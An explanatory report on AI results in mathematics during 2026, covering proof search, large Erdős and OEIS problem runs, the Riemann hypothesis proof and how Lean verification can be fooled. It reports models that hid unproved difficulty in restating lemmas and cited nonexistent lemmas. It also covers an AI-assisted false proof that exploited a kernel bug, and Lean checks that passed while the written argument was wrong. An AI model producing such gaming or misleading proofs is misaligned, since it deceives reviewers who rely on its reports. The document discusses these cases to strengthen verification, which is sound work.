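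The AlphaProof Nexus system starts from a Lean file with the exact statement of a theorem. The file has the word "sorry" in place of the proof, a temporary placeholder that Lean allows. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces it with a proof sketch, which may have several smaller gaps, each marked "sorry". Lean checks the sketch and returns an error message for any step that does not follow, and the model revises the sketch. The search succeeds when Lean accepts a version with no gaps.

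The full system can also send a gap to AlphaProof, a more specialised DeepMind program for proving theorems in Lean, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. It evolves sketches too, much as AlphaEvolve evolves programs. Evolution needs a way to rank unfinished sketches, but a proof is either complete or not, so a cheaper language model compares the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into ratings like those used in chess.

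One of its successes answers a question that had been open since 1996. Let A be the whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and let B be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The question is whether, as one counts upwards, the share of numbers that are the sum of a member of A and a member of B always stays above some fixed positive level, or at times falls as close to zero as one likes.

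In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the model wrote a plan with four subsidiary statements, or lemmas. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model then broke that lemma into smaller ones by looking at places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. AlphaProof proved them all, which completed the proof that the share falls towards zero.

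The closeness of 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 shows why the idea helps. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so a sum of two members below these limits is at most 206. Any other sum is at least 243, so none of the numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum. The proof uses larger and larger near-coincidences to thin out the sums step by step.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 formal statements from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems by Paul Erdős and others. It settled nine, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each. However, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the proofs unambiguously settle only four of those. For the other three, the proofs cover some parts, a variant, or certain readings of an ambiguous word. The system also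 proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

In failed attempts, the model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original claim in slightly different words, even when prompted not to. It also cited nonexistent lemmas as known results. Lean accepts neither as a complete proof, because "sorry", its placeholder for a missing proof, is still in the code.

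The plain loop of Gemini and Lean did better than Tsoukalas and colleagues had expected. When they tried it on the nine statements already solved, it solved them all, though at a higher cost on the hardest. The same loop with smaller models solved none. In *OEIS Open* (2026), three later general models resolved between 22 and 30 per cent of the same 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 per conjecture, compared with 9 per cent for the specialised system, AlphaProof Nexus. The quality of the underlying model seems to matter more than the system built around it.

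### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős posed the problem in 1946 and later offered $500 for an answer. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, reports that the model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical language and in a single attempt. People then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

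A row of n points one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs at that distance, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found more pairs in the grid by choosing a longer distance as the unit. In a large grid, a point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances of 5 into 1. Well-chosen longer distances give even more neighbours, and the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n.

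Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is of order n^(4/3). The model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+ε) pairs.

The proof uses algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factor in systems larger than the whole numbers. The complex number a + bi, where i² = −1, represents the grid point (a, b). In this system the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a number of length 1. Adding such a number to a point moves it exactly one unit, so each of these numbers can produce pairs of points one unit apart. Every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 splits in the same way and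 gives more numbers of length 1. But each new prime also makes the denominators larger, so the grid needs many more points, and most of the gain is lost.

The new construction enlarges the number system while keeping the primes fixed. A number field extends the fractions by the roots of a polynomial, and its degree is how many fractions are needed to specify one of its numbers. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into 2f factors, which form f pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair can produce a supply of numbers of length 1 that grows exponentially with f, while the denominators stay the same.

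Each number in the field now has f complex coordinates. The construction takes the numbers in a box in this larger space and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. In fields of the right type, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so adding it moves few points far outside the box.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the box holds 10^(6f) points and each is at unit distance from about 10^f others. There are then about 10^(7f) unit-distance pairs, which is the number of points to the power 7/6. That exponent is the same for every f, whereas in Erdős's grid the exponent falls towards 1 as the number of points grows.

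Two losses could cancel the gain. Factorisation is not unique in many number fields, so some choices of factors correspond to no number. The field's numbers may also be spread so thinly that too few fall in the box. Both losses must stay small enough to preserve the gain as f grows. Work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s provides infinite towers of fields in which they do, and number theorists already knew how to make a chosen prime split at every level of a tower.

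So most of the ingredients were in print, but mathematicians had good reasons not to combine them. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explains that the natural first step is to try another fixed field. Every fixed field gives the same leading estimate as Erdős's grid, so trying one gives no hint that a sequence of larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of raising the degree, but found the prospect "very scary". Scientific American reported that most experts believed Erdős's conjecture and had put more effort into proving it than into disproving it. The model, by contrast, aimed most of its attempts at a counterexample, according to the record of its reasoning.

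OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of such towers, to check the proof, and he soon concluded that it was correct. The nine then wrote a version of only a few pages. The model had used many primes once each and had to balance their number carefully against the size of the fields. Sawin saw that a single prime, used many times, was enough. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument is short, and that people might have spent less time on a longer one.

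The rewritten proof gives an explicit ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an ε this small, n^(1+ε) reaches 2n only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so no program that scores actual arrangements of points could have found this construction. Sawin later raised ε to 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America.

### A team of agents

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the distribution of primes lie on one vertical line. After decades of work, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent in August.

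Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Two developed the key ideas, and 13 sent them suggestions. Another 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

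Claude obtained the new bound by combining recent results by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Hugh Montgomery had introduced techniques for studying the zeros in 1973, but they assumed the hypothesis was true. The four mathematicians showed how to use them without that assumption. In the resulting setting, zeros on the line account for the positive part of an expression and zeros off the line account for the negative part. Claude treated the two parts together and used an inequality to bound the size of the positive part from two totals.

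A simpler inequality uses two totals to give a minimum count. If a list of numbers has a positive sum S and their squares add up to T, at least S²/T of the numbers are positive. For ten numbers with S = 8 and T = 10, S²/T is 6.4, so at least 7 must be positive, since the count is a whole number.

To check the result, subagents searched for counterexamples, proved it again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to see whether someone had already found it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the proof, and two outside experts, including Dan Goldston, whose work the result builds on, examined the paper. Claude and another employee also produced a Lean version. Anthropic does not compare this approach with a single agent working for the same length of time, so it is hard to tell how much using several agents mattered. The company did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the hypothesis,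 but in November a proof found with Claude raised the figure to 100 per cent.

### Thousands of problems at once

Litt notes that mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems. In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). The company then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems, about 9 per cent of those tried. It soon withdrew three of the manuscripts.

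The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) found that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. That left roughly 400 for people to check by reading.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, models from two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which n variables can each be true or false. The input is a list of conditions on three variables at a time, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed c > 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

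*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(n × log log n/√(log n)), leaving out constants and less important factors. The multiplier of n shrinks towards zero, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every fixed c > 0. But the multiplier shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and still one half when n has 78 digits.

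The algorithm has no practical use, because Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. The result matters for theory because researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, including finding large groups of network members who are all linked to each other. Those arguments no longer establish that the problems are hard, though they may still be.

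Soon after OpenAI, Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The company writes that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, though people may still have chosen the question and prepared the paper. Since two companies' models reached the same result in the same month, the result probably didn't depend on one lucky run.

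Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof that accepts a weaker bound to make the argument clearer. Computational Complexity recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported another simple refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. As with the unit distance problem, people simplified the argument quickly once they knew the result was true.

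### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

The unit distance, Jacobian and Grad results were all counterexamples. The 3-SAT algorithm is one too, in a sense, because a single fast method refutes a claim about all methods. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine who wrote the *Remarks*, at first thought that the model had proved the unit distance conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. Gowers could imagine a computer finding a counterexample "by trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky", whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

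*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, tests the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before the post, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any one of those years was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI results (a fifth) than of human results over the past decade (a quarter).

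Counterexamples may be easier than proofs for AI to find even if they make up a small share of its results. Suppose a model tries 900 true conjectures and 100 false ones, and proves 90 of the true ones and refutes 20 of the false ones. Counterexamples are less than a fifth of its results, but it succeeds with 20 per cent of the false conjectures and only 10 per cent of the true ones. Researchers can detect such a difference only if they know which problems the models tried and failed to solve. The comparison with human results helps somewhat, but people rarely publish their failures either.

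The distinction between proofs and counterexamples is also blurry, because disproving a conjecture can require proving a general theorem. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that some networks need infinitely many colours to give linked points different colours, even though every finite part is very close to needing only two. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra disproved this in 2026. Because the conjecture was that such networks exist, no single network could refute it. The model had to prove that three colours are enough for any network whose finite parts are close enough to needing two.

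### What unreported failures hide

Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's remark that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Liu records that OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems on 1 August 2026, each with a Lean proof. Readers cannot tell from a list of ten solved problems whether the model tried ten or a thousand.

To get a proper success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. Lean checked the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

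The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of solving a hard open problem at roughly $10,000 when failed attempts are included. They made further attempts with varying budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. One of these was probably Erdős's oldest open problem, from 1931, about sets of numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. By then the total cost had passed $220,000, or more than $40,000 per solution.

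Luck played a part as well. Astra solved the problem about colouring networks in all six attempts, but it solved two other problems in only one attempt out of three. A company that reports only its best run can make an occasional success look like a dependable ability.

The table gives results for which the number of problems tried is public.

| System | Problems | Tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
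| Aletheia, December 2025 | Erdős problems | 700 | 4 on its own (0.6%) |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | Erdős statements in Lean | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | Integer-sequence conjectures | 492 | 44 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026 | Integer-sequence conjectures | 492 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Difficult Erdős conjectures | 68 | 2 (3%) |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, October 2026 | Open problems | About 4,000 | Solutions or progress on 372 (9%) |

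The percentages can't be used to rank the systems because the problems differ too much. Astra's 3 per cent on conjectures that Bloom picked for their difficulty is arguably more impressive than 30 per cent on conjectures about integer sequences, since some of those conjectures may have had little attention before.

Unreported failures do not change how many problems have been solved, so they do not affect the count of 32 in djbinder's census. A fixed list prevents anyone from choosing the problems after seeing the results. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked five existing lists, including the Millennium Prize problems, and found that AI had helped solve three of their problems that year. But neither count shows how many attempts each solution took, what those attempts cost, or how often a model produced a convincing but wrong proof.

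Wrong proofs take up experts' time. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. When Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems, graders had to work through 200 solutions to find the 13 (6.5 per cent) that were correct in a meaningful sense, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

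## How does a computer check a proof, and what can it miss?

A proof assistant can do much of the work of checking whether a proof is correct. Most mathematicians who use one use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. In November 2026, Lean accepted a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could explain from beginning to end. How much confidence such a result justifies depends on exactly what the program checks and what it assumes.

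### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Programming languages sort values into types. The number 3 has the type "whole number", and a function that expects a whole number can't be given a piece of text. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating every statement as a type and a proof of it as a value, or term, of that type. There is a term of type "2 + 2 = 4" but none of type "2 + 2 = 5". Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has the type its author gives it, which is a mechanical task.

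Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap_and (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and states that, for any statements A and B, if "A and B" is true, then "B and A" is too. The arrow makes this statement the type of functions that turn a proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with the proof of A first and the proof of B second. The function on the second line takes such a pair, calls it h, and returns its halves in the opposite order. If the function didn't swap them, it would give a proof of A where the type requires a proof of B, and Lean would reject the proof.

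Statements about all whole numbers work the same way. The proof is a function that takes any number n and returns a proof for that n, so one finite term covers infinitely many cases.

Hardly anyone writes long proofs in this form. People and language models mostly write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases", and the tactics build the term. A tactic may have bugs, or a model may have chosen it by guesswork, but neither affects the check. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished term against fixed rules of logic, regardless of who or what wrote it.

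Proofs can also cite theorems that others have already put into Lean. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

### What people still have to trust

Even when the kernel accepts a proof, five things outside the proof have to be right.

| What must be right | How it can go wrong | Usual defence |
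|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | It differs from what mathematicians mean | An expert reads it |
| The definitions beneath it | A word such as "prime" has a slightly wrong meaning | Authors use only definitions that experts have vetted |
| The axioms | The author has added an assumption or left a gap | Lean lists everything the theorem assumes |
| The kernel | A bug lets a false proof through | Several independently written kernels check the proof |
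| The build | Code that runs during checking tampers with the result | A sandbox isolates the code |

Software can largely handle the last three, but the first two need human judgement because Lean has no access to what its users intended.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, but subtraction must still return a natural number for every pair of them, so by convention 0 − 1 is 0. The seemingly obvious statement "n − 1 is less than n for every n" therefore fails in Lean at n = 0, and Lean will accept a proof that some natural number equals itself minus one.

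A theorem can also be true but empty, because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has no counterexamples because no such prime exists, and its proof only has to show that the conditions contradict each other. The contradiction is obvious here, but a research theorem may have twenty conditions, and a contradiction between two of them can be hard to see.

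*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, includes a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard's version leaves out "positive", which makes it false in Lean, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it. People tend to notice such mistakes when every attempt at a proof fails. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof and nothing looks wrong.

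To understand a formal statement, a reader must also read any definitions it takes from elsewhere. Buzzard reports that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. To know what that theorem means, a reader must trust about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. The proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, because the classification would probably be false if one of the groups were defined incorrectly.

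Such libraries are growing fast. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into Lean. But they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible, and think a poor job would probably do lasting damage.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems from October that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

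A Lean proof can also take a difficult result as a hypothesis instead of proving it. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard recalls that less than a week after the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean version of it. This version proved that the conjecture is false if a deep theorem of number theory holds. That theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove, and there was no Lean proof of it. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided the model Sol to a version without that assumption, which took three weeks and ran to 1.2 million lines.

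People can disagree about whether an accurate formal statement is the right question, and a proof checker cannot settle that dispute. In September OpenAI proved, with a Lean version of the proof, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the Millennium Prize problem allows such a force, but Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole".

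### Guarding against gaps and tricks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious as a precaution, because nobody has looked at what the code does.

The simplest check is a single command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those behind the results it cites. Lean has three standard axioms: two statements are equal if each implies the other, an element can be chosen from any non-empty type, and related objects become equal in a quotient, the construction that merges them. An extra axiom appears in the list if "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, remains in the theorem's proof or in any result it relies on. The list also includes any axioms the author has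 added, such as one that simply asserts the theorem.

That list is reliable only if nothing has interfered with Lean itself. Lean is also a programming language, and building a proof runs code written by the proof's author, which could delete files or change how Lean interprets the statement. In a forum discussion, Rute (2025) worried about "subtle hacks" in long AI-written proofs and wanted people to need to read only the theorem statement and its definitions.

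A tool called comparator now does this. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate "challenge" file. Comparator builds the AI's code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine, and exports the raw proof as data. Outside the sandbox, the kernel checks this data, and comparator checks that the theorem matches the challenge. According to the documentation on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, a pass guarantees that the two statements are the same, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it, provided that the kernel and sandbox work properly.

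In July 2026 the kernel itself turned out to have a bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that had no gaps. Under the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true and from which anything can be proved. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel dropped certain unused parts of a definition before checking them, so it could miss a part that made no sense. The developers proposed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

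Kumar's code had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. That version had a different bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. The part of the false proof that the official kernel never inspected was built in a form that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Running several kernels is therefore a strong defence against accidents but a weaker one against someone who searches for flaws in all of them, especially if the kernels share code or ideas.

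In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) knows of no AI agent that tried to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. But AI has made such bugs much easier to find. The Lean developers responded by encouraging more proof checkers, and a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, now ranks 36 of them, primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept.

They also wanted a checker with a proof of its own reliability. Under Joachim Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and a formal proof that it cannot accept a false statement as long as ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, guards against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a working program.

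This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. A hidden flaw would still have to get past several programs with different designs.

### Seventeen million lines

The hardest test of these defences so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published an archive of Lean code containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note with it, but no paper. The archive also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

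*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the note gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November and describes the mathematics only in fragments. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis, about curves in number systems with finitely many elements. The method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so that (x − 2)³ has three zeros at 2. If such a polynomial has ten zeros at every point of interest, there can be at most ten points. For ordinary whole numbers, a repeated zero has no obvious counterpart.

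Alpöge credits Claude with the idea that closed this gap. The idea imitates repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude's suggestion came late in the argument. Alpöge openly admits to not yet having mastered large parts of the proof. A prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

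The archive has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and no comments. Over the six weeks of the timeline, that averages about 400,000 lines a day, far too many for people to type or read.

What people do have to read is short. This is Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis:

```
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
  (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
  s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Riemann's hypothesis is not about the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the statement would be false if it included them. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere. The condition s ≠ 1 ensures that this artificial value makes no difference.

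The remaining question is what `riemannZeta` means. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the function and the formal statement of the hypothesis were added to Mathlib. This happened more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adapted them to this proof. The same project used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in sequences like the one above, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong.

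Checking began within hours, and by that evening Sutherland (2026) had recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled without errors and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, which ruled out a doctored library. The kernel nanoda accepted the full exported proof in less than half an hour.

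The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The certificate follows four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one? Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
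- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with a challenge file that used only Mathlib, and both found an exact match.
- Does the proof hold up without help from a bug? Several kernels accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron. They worked on the exported data, out of reach of any harmful code in the archive.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the official kernel accepted all 175,187 files and that nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other items on which the theorems depend. Both Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran their checks with Claude Code, made by the company whose model helped find the proof. But the kernels produced the verdicts, and both published material that lets others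 repeat the checks.

Maier notes that on 22 November the official kernel had still not finished checking the full exported proof, although it had accepted every file in a separate run. This became less important on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's. Rubinstein ran comparator on the compact edition with six kernels, and after five hours all six had accepted it. The university's computers did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with it gave the same result.

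Another check helps show whether the formal statement means what it should. Volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so a misstated hypothesis would be unlikely to give the right limit. Maier reports that even before the shorter version appeared, Sutherland had told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here" was approximately zero.

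The certificate covers only the Dirichlet L-functions in the archive, which is less than some headlines suggested. People often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families of functions, and those cases remain open. The certificate also doesn't explain the proof in a way that people can follow. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide to the proof still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

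### Lean and human referees

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After several years, the referees were only 99 per cent certain of it. Hales and others then produced a formal proof, which a computer could check. It took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, using 13 million lines. Translating proofs into formal language had been too much work for most mathematicians, but AI now does much of it.

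Mathematicians can therefore ask for Lean code before they spend time on an AI's argument. In July a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page document with a counterexample that Sol had found to a 60-year-old question by Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard declined to read AI-written prose and asked for a formal version. Four hours later Claude Fable had produced 1,076 lines of Lean, and Buzzard took less than five minutes to confirm that the statement was the right one, that it used only Mathlib's concepts, and that the proof compiled. Larger projects need more than a laptop to compile. The Fermat code exhausted the memory on Buzzard's computer, and Buzzard could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

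Lean is most useful for catching small errors deep inside an argument, which tired readers overlook. Buzzard once had language models write an account of a standard theory and missed a false claim when he read it. A formalisation tool found the claim and gave an explicit counterexample. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not come with Lean code.

A Lean check may not test the written argument that a referee reads. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for a Lean version of the same argument, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof,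 so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

They found similar gaps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. One lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of a solution by using four extra derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean version needs five. The weaker version was evidently good enough, because Lean accepted the final theorem. But the weaker version does not show that the paper's lemma is correct, so anyone who cites the lemma would be relying on a step that Lean never checked. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any other.

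They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often AI translations go wrong in practice, and neither can a few examples.

A referee can also object that a result is already known, that a condition makes it trivial, or that the theorem is not the one the introduction promises. The kernel can't check for any of these. It therefore makes sense for referees to let Lean check the steps and spend the time saved reading the statement, the definitions and the claims in the surrounding text. Some authors already check their proofs in Lean before a referee sees the paper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their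 own results.

AI also helps to check papers that have no formal version. In the same month as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without Lean. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. People still have to assess those objections, whereas a kernel gives a definite answer.

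In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman would claim to know a result is true only after studying the argument and finding it convincing. By that standard, mathematicians also rely on authority whenever they cite a theorem from a journal without working through its proof. But anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check of a proof.

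## What has AI done for the control and design of fusion machines?

Fusion researchers have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so they test what AI produces with simulations and, where a machine exists, with real plasma. They use AI for control, which means adjusting a machine while it runs to keep the plasma in place and stable, and for design, which means choosing the magnetic field and coils before construction. Learned controllers have run on several tokamaks, but the AI-assisted stellarator designs described below exist only as computer models.

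### The control loop

Physicists call one run of a tokamak a shot. On DIII-D, a large tokamak in San Diego, a shot typically lasts four or five seconds, and the control system repeats the following cycle throughout. Sensors measure quantities such as the magnetic field, temperature and density. Software estimates the state of the plasma from these readings and may also predict how it will change. A controller then sends commands to the actuators, the parts of the machine that act on the plasma, such as coils, heating beams and gas valves. Fixed limits cap each command to protect the machine.

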